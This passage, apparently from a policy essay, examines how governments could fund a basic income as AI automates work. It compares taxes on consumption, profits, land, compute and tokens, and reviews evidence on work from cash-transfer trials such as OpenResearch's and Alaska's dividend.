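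Nayebi treats the fixed fraction of automated tasks as a cautious assumption, arguing that more automation could only lower the threshold. But in the usual version, this assumption rules out the result, because the capital share falls as machines improve unless more tasks are automated. It is also an odd way to represent a world without enough jobs, since people still do 58 percent of the tasks however capable AI becomes.

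*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models how output and incomes change as the fraction of automated tasks rises from zero to one. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal amounts of capital and labour, almost all the gains from early automation go to workers. Further automation still raises output, but the returns to capital grow faster and total wages fall. Eventually a machine and a worker earn the same, and further automation brings no gain without more capital. At that point, capital and labour each receive half of all income. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, the economy reaches this point when machines do ten-elevenths of the tasks, and capital's income is ten times labour's. Capital can therefore receive a very high share of income only if machines are plentiful and can do most tasks.

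How fast automation spreads may depend on how good machines get. It does in *Data-Driven Automation*, where capital's share of income eventually approaches 100 percent. If tasks were very easy to substitute for one another, better machines would raise capital's share directly, because customers would switch to the goods and services that machines produced cheaply.

A government has more control over public capture than over the other factors in these models. Raising it from 15 to 30 percent brings in as much as doubling the capital share from 40 to 80 percent would, as long as capital income doesn't shrink in response. In the revised paper, Nayebi defines capture as what the government actually receives, and warns that a higher official tax rate may not raise it if companies invest less or move their profits abroad. Increasing capture from 33 to 50 percent would raise more revenue unless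 it reduced capital income by about a third or more.

Compensating workers for lost wages would take a larger share of capital income than a $12,000 payment. Between the last two rows of the table, automation spreads from 60 to 80 percent of tasks, and total wages fall by almost half even though output grows by almost a third. The government would have to collect about 26 percent of capital income to make up that loss, on top of whatever it needed for schools, hospitals and pensions. Only the highest-taxing countries in the European Union collect that much today.

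## Taxes that could replace taxes on wages

Taxes on labour raise about three-quarters of American federal tax revenue, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). In 2023 payroll taxes brought in about 36 percent of the total and the individual income tax about 49 percent. Roughly four-fifths of the income tax came from wages and retirement income. Payroll taxes mostly fund retirement and healthcare programmes. As *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, a company that replaces staff with software therefore reduces the funding for programmes that support workers.

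Other rich countries depend on wages somewhat less. Across the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries, taxes averaged 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, the highest level on record. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) puts social security contributions at 25.5 percent of tax revenue in 2023 and personal income tax at 23.7 percent. Wages supply more than half of personal income tax in all 29 countries that provided a breakdown, so they directly supply between 37 and 49 percent of the average member's tax revenue. Consumption taxes bring in 31 percent, corporate tax 12 percent and property taxes 5 percent.

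Governments are not yet shifting taxes away from wages. Social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 OECD countries in 2024, according to the OECD (2025). But corporate tax's average share of revenue across 135 jurisdictions also rose, from 12.3 percent in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that consumption taxes should take over as wages shrink. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into their analysis.) They begin with the limits of taxing work. In their model, the most that a government can raise from wages, as a share of GDP, is

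(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax lowers their pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 percent of income, a wage tax can raise at most 46 percent of GDP. If capital receives 80 percent, the maximum falls to 18 percent, and reaching it would require a 91 percent tax on wages.

Taxing capital income instead of wages would penalise saving if the tax fell on ordinary returns each year. Suppose someone earns $100, saves it for 30 years at 5 percent interest, and then spends it. With a 25 percent consumption tax, the savings grow to $432 and buy goods worth $346 before tax. A 20 percent wage tax has the same effect, because it leaves $80 to save, which also grows to $346. But if the government also taxes the interest at 20 percent each year, the $80 grows to only $259. People then have less reason to save,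 and the economy builds fewer machines.

A new consumption tax also reduces what existing savings can buy. At 25 percent, it works like a 20 percent wage tax plus a one-time 20 percent levy on everyone's wealth. Nobody can avoid that levy by saving less, because the wealth already exists. Today, a consumption tax discourages work about as much as a wage tax does, because an hour's pay buys less. Once few people work, that drawback largely disappears, and the tax falls mainly on people who own capital. In the extreme case where no one works, Korinek and Lockwood show that very high consumption taxes, with the revenue paid out equally, could bring everyone close to the same level of consumption without discouraging investment.

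They don't recommend going that far. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent would raise as much as all American taxes do now. If the government also paid everyone $15,000 a year, the rate would be about 63 percent. But the tax would raise prices, so the payment would buy goods worth only about $9,200 before tax. For people to be able to buy goods worth $15,000 before tax, the government would have to pay each person $27,500 a year and charge 83 percent, though it would get much of the money back when people spent it. The tax would replace every other tax, so a rate this high is less alarming than it looks.

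If output doubled and other public spending grew in proportion, the rate would be 57 percent. With ten times the output, it would be 41 percent. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft, Weinzierl (2025) expects abundance to keep the necessary rates fairly low. The calculation is consistent with this if growth is very fast and the payment rises only with prices. If the payment rises with output, the rate stays at 83 percent.

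A consumption tax would fall heavily on people who are about to spend their savings, including pensioners who already paid income tax on the wages they saved. Rich people could delay paying it by reinvesting. Korinek and Lockwood suggest a progressive version that taxes each person's income minus what they save, at rates that rise with that amount.

High rates also encourage people to buy on the black market or do more at home. A tax on dishwashers, for example, leads some people to wash up by hand, which takes time they could have used better. The harm from these distortions grows roughly with the square of the rate, so a 60 percent tax does about four times as much harm as a 30 percent one. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think governments may eventually want different rates for different goods, such as higher ones for digital services that are easy to monitor, although most economists today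 prefer a uniform rate.

### Corporate profit

A corporate tax falls on what companies earn after deducting their costs. Owners bear much of it, but if it discourages investment, workers may get lower wages and customers may pay higher prices. How much it discourages investment depends on the deductions.

Suppose a company buys a $100 robot and the profit tax is 30 percent. If the company can deduct the whole cost at once, its tax bill falls by $30, so its owners in effect put up $70 and the government puts up $30. If the robot brings in $105 the next year, the government takes $31.50 and the owners keep $73.50, a 5 percent return on their $70, which is the same return they would earn without the tax. If the company has no competitors and the robot brings in $200, the government takes $60. The robot is still worth buying in both cases, which makes this design attractive if AI produces large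 monopoly profits.

To treat gains and losses equally, however, the government would have to send refunds to companies that lose money, which could include AI companies for years. It also can't easily tell monopoly profit from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. And if companies can also deduct interest, a tax meant to spare ordinary investment can subsidise it. Korinek and Lockwood note that American rules already subsidise some investments funded by debt.

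Taxes on profits lose the most revenue when companies build their next factory in another country, or leave a factory where it is and record its profit elsewhere. Governments can limit this if they raise their rates together.

### Capital gains and wealth

Most countries tax capital gains only when the owner sells, which rewards people for waiting. Shares worth $100 that grow 8 percent a year are worth about $1,006 after 30 years. If the owner then sells, a 20 percent tax on the gain leaves $825, while the same rate on each year's gain leaves $643. Taxing gains every year would therefore raise much more from people with large holdings. But the founder of a private company might not have the cash to pay, and tax officials would have to value companies whose shares nobody trades.

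A wealth tax has the same valuation problem, and it takes a larger share of ordinary returns than of high ones. A 2 percent tax takes half the income from an asset that earns 4 percent, but a tenth of the income from one that earns 20 percent. If AI makes a few companies extraordinarily profitable, a profit tax would collect more of that gain than a wealth tax with the same effect on ordinary savers.

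In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, wealth taxes reduce inequality of ownership, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Over the very long run, a 1 percent wealth tax lowers the coefficient from 0.63 to 0.19, and a 2 percent tax lowers it to 0.15. Higher rates don't lower it further, mostly because owners move more of their wealth abroad. An income tax that funds a basic income lowers the coefficient only to 0.58. The simulation probably overstates these effects, because it lets the state take shares as payment at their book value, without any fall in share prices.

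Growiec and colleagues disagree with Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital. They think taxes on capital, including chips and robots, are among the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently, because physical capital ends up receiving nearly all income in their account of full automation. Much of the disagreement is about what owners do with their money. A consumption tax will eventually collect a share if they spend it, but if they reinvest nearly everything for decades, a government relying on that tax will have little to pay out in the meantime.

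### Land

A tax on the value of land, excluding buildings, falls entirely on economic rent. The people who own land when the tax begins bear most of it, because buyers will then pay less for the land. Suppose a plot earns $10,000 a year and buyers want a 5 percent return, so it sells for $200,000. If the government takes half the rent from now on, the price falls to $100,000 and the current owner loses the other $100,000. Later buyers pay the tax each year, but the lower purchase price compensates them for it.

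This effect limits how much a land tax can raise. Altman's proposed levy of 2.5 percent on $30 trillion of American private land would raise $750 billion a year if land prices stayed the same. But if land yields 5 percent now, buyers would soon require 7.5 percent to cover the levy, and prices would fall by a third. Revenue would then be about $500 billion a year, or roughly $1,500 a person. This could pay for a tenth of a $15,000 basic income, and more if automation made land scarcer relative to everything else.

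Land can't move abroad, so a land tax would lose revenue mainly through bad valuation. Owners may persuade assessors that most of a property's value comes from the building. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and perhaps unique datasets. They warn that some resources only look fixed. Heavy taxes on rare earth deposits, for example, could discourage companies from looking for new ones.

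### Energy, robots, compute and tokens

Several proposals would tax AI more directly:

| Tax | What it discourages | How companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for data centres | Using power, including for valuable work | Build data centres abroad |
| Robots | Automation in factories and warehouses | Classify robots as ordinary machines |
| Compute | Building data centres and training models | Rent chips in other countries |
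| Tokens | Using AI for tasks that need a lot of text | Change how they count tokens, or use foreign models |
| AI companies' revenue | Selling AI at low margins | Record the sales elsewhere |

AI companies would pass part of these taxes on to their customers, especially if competition had already cut their margins. An energy tax can fall on the wrong companies, because a model's electricity use may have little to do with its profits. It would also raise little money. If American data centres used 500 terawatt-hours a year, more than a tenth of the country's electricity, a tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise $25 billion. Giving each adult $12,000 a year would require a tax of about $6.50 per kilowatt-hour, which would close the data centres.

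Korinek and Lockwood distinguish mainly between AI services that people buy for themselves and machines that businesses use to produce something else. Suppose a bakery can pay a worker $1 to make a cake or pay 95 cents for a robot to do it. A 10 percent tax on robots raises the robot's cost to $1.045, so the bakery keeps the worker. The cake then takes 5 cents more in resources to make, and the government collects nothing from the tax. A 10 percent tax on cakes would raise money either way, and the bakery would still choose the robot. Taxes on business inputs can also pile up when one company's product is another's input.

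For now, Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's chatbot subscription or robot cleaner but exempt AI that businesses use. They compare a tax on AI infrastructure to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* instead suggests a consumption tax on companies' use of AI, to make them think more carefully before replacing people.

The bakery example supports Korinek and Lockwood only if the worker could do something else worth $1. If the worker would otherwise be unemployed for years, keeping them costs society less than it seems. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing machines that replace labour can steer companies towards technology that makes workers more productive. But the tax stops having this effect once machines have made human labour nearly worthless, which is when a basic income would need the most money.

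Research on robot taxes mostly supports small or temporary ones. The survey *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) describes a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which the government should tax robots while workers who cannot switch occupations are in the labour force, and stop once they retire. Thuemmel found that a robot tax adds almost no benefit if the government sets income taxes well. Bastani and Waldenström consider robot taxes implausible in the near future, partly because officials would have to distinguish robots from similar machines. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) found that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual work.

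Token taxes have attracted the most political interest in the United States. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes proposals from the investor Mark Cuban for a federal charge per token and from Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo for a 10 percent surcharge on token charges to help displaced workers. A fixed charge per token soon becomes too high or too low as prices change. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would have added 9 percent to the average price in March 2026 and 15 percent in September, according to Kharazian's figures for American businesses. AI companies also decide how their software divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. *Position* (2026), which favours token taxes, proposes enforcing them through a three-stage system of audits.

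Revenue is a more stable tax base than the number of tokens. Amodei has suggested a tax of about 3 percent of revenue. If AI companies sold $1 trillion of services a year in the United States, that would raise $30 billion, or about $90 a person. Growiec and colleagues expect any tax on AI software to matter less as software's share of income falls.

### When owners or AI systems stop spending

Korinek and Lockwood describe a second stage in which AI systems produce most output and use a growing share of it, for example to build more data centres and power plants. Very little of that share would ever become human consumption, so a consumption tax would miss most of it. The same problem could arise without autonomous AI, if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest of their income.

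At that point Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital itself. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI systems own capital worth $1,000 and, after using some of their output for their own purposes, have $1,200 a year later. A 4 percent tax takes $48, about a quarter of the year's gain, and lets the capital grow by 15 percent a year. A 10 percent tax takes $120 but cuts growth to 8 percent. After about 15 years, the lower rate brings in more revenue each year.

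In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year, regardless of the AI's productivity or goals. If people are less willing to wait for future gains, the best rate in this example is about 11 percent. The tax could build on existing corporate taxes, but it would have to cover capital that the AI reinvests as well as its accounting profit.

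Weinzierl thinks taxing capital will be easier than this suggests if people are still in charge. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and profits. He thinks they do so partly to make the economic system legitimate, and that in a very rich world this legitimacy could matter more than some lost investment. But he asks why AI would let people tax it if they are not in charge of it. Korinek and Lockwood's formula assumes that the government can still collect taxes, so it doesn't cover that case.

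### Doubts about a basic income

Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, agrees that consumption taxes will probably have to rise, but he would rather use the money to top up people's earnings than to fund a large, permanent UBI. The top-ups would also cover meaningful work that pays little today and new jobs that public investment creates. He thinks such a UBI is likely to "prove limited in its ability to help societies healthily navigate" the change, though he says nobody can be sure without trying one.

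Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that found that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to take a job. Work might make politics more stable, for example, or give people friends and a routine. But a wage subsidy pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, so if machines took nearly all jobs, the government would have to create jobs as well as subsidize them.

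Bastani and Waldenström are more cautious about the whole shift. After allowing for depreciation, they find that labour received between 70 and 90 percent of national income in most OECD countries in both 1995 and 2021. They therefore see no reason yet to move taxes from labour to capital. They describe a UBI as much more expensive than existing welfare systems and expect it to discourage study and work, although they say some form of it may be "the only sensible policy" in the very long run. Their evidence predates August 2024, so it is a better argument against raising capital taxes immediately than against preparing to raise them.

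### The same payment with different taxes

Benzell and Ye (2024) tested how much the choice of tax matters in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, a white paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Their model divides the world into 17 regions, each with companies that decide whether to adopt new technology that uses more capital. In the main scenario, labour's share of American income falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would. Capital's share rises from about 34 percent to 60 percent by 2060, and American GDP in 2050 is more than 70 percent higher than it otherwise would be.

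They then gave every American $5,000 a year, in 2022 dollars, on top of existing benefits:

| How the government funds it | Lowest-earning 76 percent | Higher earners |
|---|---|---|
| An increase in all current personal taxes | Better off | Worse off |
| A higher income tax on top earners | Better off, by the most | Worse off |
| A value-added tax on all consumption | Better off | Worse off |
| A higher corporate tax in the United States alone | Worse off | Worse off |

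With any of the first three taxes, GDP in 2050 is 2 to 3 percent lower than without the basic income, a small loss compared with the gain from automation. The corporate tax fails because companies that use a lot of capital move abroad, which shrinks the tax base. Benzell and Ye acknowledge that it would work better if countries raised their rates together. Their model lets capital move very freely, so the result probably exaggerates how quickly a real company would leave its American factories, power supply and customers. The basic income they model is also about $5,000, a third of the payment in the $15,000 scheme, and a larger payment would need higher taxes.

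A basic income matters more in the model when automation mostly benefits highly skilled people. In that scenario, the wages of the lowest-earning 76 percent fall from 22 to 4 percent of GDP by 2060, and everyone in that group born before 2060 is worse off than they would be without the faster automation.

The model also predicts harm to countries that adopt AI late. American companies want so much capital that interest rates rise around the world, and investors leave poorer regions. World GDP in 2050 is almost the same as it would be without the faster automation. In more extreme scenarios, Benzell and Ye found that some countries, such as Mexico and those in sub-Saharan Africa, could not afford even the welfare payments they already plan to make.

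### Countries that import AI

Suppose an American AI company sells £100 of services in Britain through a local subsidiary. Running the service costs £60, and the subsidiary pays its parent £40 for the right to use the model. That leaves the subsidiary no profit, so it owes nothing under Britain's 25 percent corporate tax.

A global minimum tax of 15 percent reduces the gain from this but doesn't necessarily help Britain. If the parent records the £40 in a country that taxes profits at 5 percent, the minimum tax adds £4, which normally goes to that country or to the parent's home country. Another OECD plan, Pillar One, would move some taxing rights to the countries where companies sell, but it was not yet in force when Bastani and Waldenström described it in 2024.

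Consumption taxes also lose some of their appeal when AI companies are foreign. Britain can charge value-added tax on these companies' services, but British customers bear much of it. For Korinek and Lockwood, the main attraction of a consumption tax is that it reaches the wealth of AI companies' owners, but foreign owners spend most of their money in their own countries, where a British tax doesn't apply.

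Britain could instead tax the £40 fee as it leaves the country. A 30 percent withholding tax would collect £12. Or it could tax the subsidiary's revenue at 10 percent and collect £10. A revenue tax is harder to avoid, but a company pays it even when it makes a loss, and may raise its prices to cover it.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* compares these options for a country like Britain, where foreign companies own the AI. In the long run, AI profits worth about 13 percent of output leave the country each year. The foreign owners use them to buy up domestic companies and other capital:

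| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital, as a share of output | Domestic capital that foreigners own |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy, with data centres at home | 5.2% | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because the robots are in the country, but competition has driven down the profit from owning them. Most of the lasting profit comes from the AI model, which the robot tax doesn't cover. In the simulation, the levy depends on where customers use the AI, so moving the data centres abroad doesn't change it.

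The simulation then adds unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs. If the government relies on income tax, its revenue shrinks as wages disappear and its net worth stays low. If it also taxes AI profits, it can pay the benefits and build up assets worth more than twice yearly output. However, these benefits go only to people without work. Paying every American adult $12,000 would cost 11 percent of GDP, and even the combined policy in the last row of the table raises less than half of that.

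The most important assumption behind these results is that owners of AI can keep a quarter of the value added in cognitive work as pure profit. That figure comes from research on markups in other industries, and according to the paper, the leading AI companies were still losing money in June 2026. If profits rose to a quarter of output, the same taxes would raise much more. The case in which owners buy up domestic capital is also extreme. If they instead took all their profits home as imported goods, they would own none of that capital, but the country would invest less and its output would fall by about a quarter.

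The taxes would also be harder to use than the table suggests. Tax treaties usually cap withholding taxes well below 30 percent. In the model, if AI companies can move their recorded profits, revenue from a stronger set of taxes drops from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. If they can offer less AI in response to the taxes, output falls by about a fifth in the long run, although revenue stays about the same as a share of output. The United States may also retaliate. It has threatened tariffs against countries with digital taxes, and Canada and India have since dropped their digital taxes.

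Countries that import AI can also support competition, for example by encouraging the use of open models that anyone can run. In the simulation, competition eliminates profits, which reduces foreign ownership but leaves almost nothing to tax. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile for a basic income if AI helps produce what is in the basket, because competition would make the basket cheaper.

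## How people respond to cash without conditions

Any of these taxes would raise less if the payments they funded led people to stop working. How much less depends on how much of the economy's output still comes from people. Suppose everyone works 10 percent fewer hours while the amount of capital stays the same. Output then falls by roughly a tenth of labour's share of income, and a $15,000 basic income, which costs 16.7 percent of GDP today, takes a slightly larger share:

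| Labour's share of income | Fall in output | Cost of the basic income, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 17.7% |
| 30% | 3% | 17.2% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 16.8% |

The loss of tax revenue is the bigger problem. Taxes on labour raise about three-quarters of American federal revenue, so a 10 percent fall in hours worked would reduce revenue by 7 or 8 percent today. If machines did nearly all the work and the government taxed their owners, the same fall would barely affect revenue. How people respond to unconditional cash therefore matters most in the early years of automation. All the evidence on that response comes from economies that still depend on human work.

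### The OpenResearch trial

The most detailed American evidence comes from a randomised trial run by the nonprofit OpenResearch. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; results revised January 2026) reports the trial's effects on work. Two charities in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low or modest incomes. Their average household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent.

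| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|
| Recipient's income, excluding the payment | $1,800 a year lower (5.4%) |
| Household's income, excluding the payment | $3,200 a year lower (6.7%) |
| Share of recipients in work | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Recipient's working hours | 1.3 a week lower |
| Average spell without a job | 0.8 months longer, compared with 7.8 |

For every extra dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. Recipients accounted for slightly more than half of that difference, and their partners, who cut their hours by about as much as recipients did, accounted for most of the rest. These figures are differences between the two groups during a period when wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly.

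Most of the drop came from people who left their main job or took longer to find one, rather than from people who shortened their week. Many low-paid jobs don't let workers choose a shorter week. At the start of the trial, 44 percent of participants with jobs said they would like to work more or fewer hours.

Vivalt and colleagues searched thoroughly but found little evidence that recipients used the security of cash payments to find a better job, study or start a business, as supporters often hope. Recipients were more likely to apply for jobs but sent fewer applications, and the jobs they got were no better. The results rule out an average rise in pay of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients took more interest in starting a business, but the share who started one barely rose, and the businesses were small (one person bought a vending machine for an apartment block). People in their 20s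 may have studied more, although the difference could be due to chance. Recipients spent the largest share of their freed time on leisure.

This cost is real but not ruinous. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the government lost about 4 cents in tax for each dollar paid out, because people on low incomes pay little tax besides payroll taxes. If the government took 30 percent of earnings, as in the basic income scheme in the first section, a 28-cent fall in earnings would cost it about 8 cents. The leisure also has some value to recipients, who chose it over income they could have earned by continuing to work as much as before.

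### Alaska and the smaller programmes

Alaska's oil dividend is much smaller than the OpenResearch payment, but everyone in the state gets it and it has no end date. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a blend of other states, as they did in their study of Alaskan prices, but this time the blend matched Alaska well. They found no effect on the share of people in work. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Some of the additional part-time workers may have cut their hours, while others may have been out of work before.

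Jones and Marinescu think the dividend had two effects on employment in Alaska that roughly cancelled out. Based on a study of lottery winners, the extra income alone should have reduced the share of Alaskans in work by about 1.7 percentage points. But people spent the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then needed staff, and research on local spending suggests that this should have added about 1 point. The predicted net fall of 0.7 points is small enough for their method to miss. Employment also held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell to other states, as one would expect if local spending helped. Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with one another and found that the dividend led people to work less. The two results are compatible because a comparison within Alaska cannot detect a boost that reaches the whole state.

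A national basic income would probably benefit less from this effect. Alaska's dividend comes from a fund that invests around the world, so it brings money into the state. A national payment funded by domestic taxes mostly moves spending from one group to another. And in a heavily automated economy, shops might meet extra demand with machines.

Vivalt and colleagues also summarise several smaller American programmes:

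| Programme | Payment | Duration | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby's First Years, for new mothers in four cities | $333 a month | 6 years | None found |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $400 a month | About 9 months | None found |
| Compton, California | About $450 a month | 2 years | Moderate fall in income |
| One-off payments during the pandemic | $500 or $2,000 | Once | Small fall in earnings, none found in employment |

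A small payment should have a small effect on work, which a modest trial may not be able to detect, so this table doesn't show that most cash payments have no effect. When Vivalt and colleagues calculated the change in earnings per dollar paid in Baby's First Years, they got a figure similar to their own.

The newest payments provide less evidence about employment. Programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area, with some funding from Google, gave people roughly $1,300 a month for a year. In an interview for Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), the New York Times reporter Eli Tan described some of the recipients. One woman, who had a toddler and was attending community college, took in her mother and sister after a death in the family. Others took their children to an amusement park or ordered whatever they wanted at a restaurant. Tan argued that economic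 data miss such things, which is fair, but the experiences of a few families cannot show whether recipients in general worked more or less.

### From a trial to a permanent national payment

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, urges caution about using American pilots to predict employment under a national scheme. Most had small samples and lost touch with many participants, and even the best ran during or soon after the pandemic. OpenResearch largely avoided the first two problems, and 96 percent of its participants still answered the main survey near the end. It also gave most weight to the later years, when the pandemic mattered less.

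The payments were also small compared with a full basic income. The average across the experiments was $7,177 a year, according to The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show*. OpenResearch paid more, $12,000 a year, but to only one person in each household. The average household in its trial had three members, so a scheme that paid every person $15,000 a year would give it $45,000. If the household still earned 28 cents less for each dollar it was given, its other income would fall by $12,600, about a quarter of what similar households received during the trial. Nobody has tested whether the response stays proportional at that size. People might cut back their work more sharply once the payment covered their rent and food, or they might keep jobs they like.

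It is less clear whether a permanent payment would affect work more than a temporary one. Kevin Corinth, an economist quoted in AEI's *UBI Needs AGI to Make Sense*, thinks the trials probably understate the effect of a permanent policy. Few people would give up a career for three years of payments if they expected to need it again afterwards. The OpenResearch results somewhat support this, since the effect on work grew during the trial and seemed to shrink towards the end, when recipients searched harder for jobs.

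The standard economic reason for expecting permanent payments to have a much larger effect doesn't fit how recipients behaved. In theory, people who know that a payment will stop should save most of it and spread the benefit over their lives. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that recipients would then have saved about 90 percent and spent only about $95 more a month, but they saved very little. If they already treated the money as ordinary income, making it permanent might change their month-to-month choices less than the theory implies. *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, describes a follow-up that may give better evidence on lasting effects by comparing the two groups from the end of the payments to March 2026.

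The trial also left out the higher tax rate that a national scheme would need, which would reduce how much people kept from an extra hour's work. Some of the richer people paying for the scheme might work longer to make up the loss. Exploratory results from the trial suggest that these effects could matter, because recipients who started above the poverty line responded more strongly to the money than poorer ones. If a basic income pushed up wages for jobs such as cleaning, some people would return to those jobs and employers would have more reason to automate.

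### The next generation's skills

No trial has lasted long enough to show what a basic income does to people who grow up with one. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, studied this with a model of the whole economy in which people can lose their jobs, cannot always borrow, and decide how much to invest in their children's skills. They found that a UBI causes large long-run welfare losses in the model under several ways of funding it. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that older people gain, while younger people and future generations lose.

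Most of the loss comes from parents investing less in their children. Taxes on earnings can reduce that investment because they reduce what skills are worth. Suppose tutoring costs a family $10,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $15,000 in today's money. The child keeps $10,500 of that at a tax rate of 30 percent, which covers the tutoring, but only $9,000 at 40 percent, which doesn't. If many families skip the tutoring, the next generation earns less, and the government has to charge a higher rate to fund the same payment.

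Kearney and Mogstad (2019) share the worry about opportunity, arguing in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* that a UBI would do very little to advance social mobility. Blei's article on Daruich and Fernández's study suggests that funding high-quality early education would do more to reduce inequality. In OpenResearch's study, parents who received the cash spent more on their children, but the children did not do much better at school. These results don't settle the matter, because the parents faced no new tax.

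The model's relevance to an automated economy depends on how automation changes the value of skills. Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk of being out of work. If machines did nearly everything, children's future wages would hardly affect tax revenue, and this objection would be weak. It is much stronger during a long transition, because children now at school may still need to work for decades.

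### What work provides besides pay

A basic income could be affordable and still leave many people worse off if they suffer without work even when they have money. The OpenResearch payments made recipients happier and improved their mental health in the first year, but both effects had faded by the second. The fading doesn't show that working less made them unhappy, since most recipients kept their jobs and people often get used to a higher income.

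Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested the value of work more directly in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They studied 745 people in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, offering some paid work, giving others a weekly cash payment of equal value, and keeping a third group for comparison. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66 percent of those who had the jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay. The benefit of a job may be unusually large in a refugee camp, because people there have very little else to do, whereas people with a basic income in an ordinary town would have friends, clubs and places to go.

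German evidence suggests that social expectations are part of the explanation. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used a survey that follows the same people over many years. Long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job showed little change on average. The most likely reason is that society expects unemployed people, but not pensioners, to work. On this account, much of the misery of unemployment comes from falling short of that expectation, and it might ease if having no job became normal.

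### Jobs or income?

Many people say they would rather have a job. For Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans in 2025 to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Few welcomed it. Young people and non-voters liked the idea of being free to pursue their own interests most, but even among them fewer than 30 percent thought this would be a good thing. More respondents wanted the government to guarantee jobs than to pay a UBI. But respondents were open to sharing the wealth, and when asked who should own the robots, they most often said that every citizen should own an equal share.

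ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses Blue Rose of designing a later survey about AI to help the Democratic Party. Even if that is right, it would not easily explain this result, since the most consistent Democratic voters were more inclined towards UBI than other groups. A separate survey, reported in Time's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026), also found a preference for jobs, with 52 percent of respondents choosing a world with guaranteed jobs and 39 percent one with guaranteed income. It covered 60 countries but only a little over 1,000 people, an average of fewer than 20 per country, which is too few to show much about any one country.

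Asking people to choose between a basic income and guaranteed jobs can also make them look more hostile to a basic income than they are. When Pew Research Center asked Americans about the two policies separately in 2017, 60 percent favoured a guaranteed income if machines could do many human jobs, and 58 percent favoured a federal programme that paid people to do tasks even if machines did them faster and more cheaply, so at least some people must have supported both. And people who prefer guaranteed jobs wouldn't necessarily be satisfied with make-work. They may be imagining useful work with colleagues, and might feel differently about a task that everyone knows a machine could do better.

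Supporters of a basic income reply that attitudes to work can change. Mureithi (2026), writing for a network of basic income advocates, argues in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that a decent standard of living should not depend entirely on whether paid work is available. Attitudes already differ widely between similar countries. In a 2019 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 43 percent of Americans supported a UBI for workers displaced by AI, compared with 77 percent of people in Britain and 75 percent in Canada. Change Research found that the Americans who called for a UBI, or for separating income from work, were mostly younger voters and Democrats. These differences show that opinion is not fixed by human nature, but not how fast it can change.

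Cash alone may not make people value work less. In an earlier version of their OpenResearch paper, Vivalt and colleagues note that recipients seemed to value work more than the comparison group did, and to think worse of people who don't work. However, most of the recipients' neighbours still had jobs, and the recipients knew they would need one again within three years.

It may also matter whether people choose to work less or lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues mention a case in which AI raises incomes broadly and many workers use the gain to take more time off. They expect this would create little demand for new government programmes, even though people would work much less. Someone who moves to a three-day week keeps some of their pay and still sees their colleagues. A monthly payment can replace lost pay, but not the colleagues a person loses when their occupation disappears at 50.

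## Why the transition could be economically unstable

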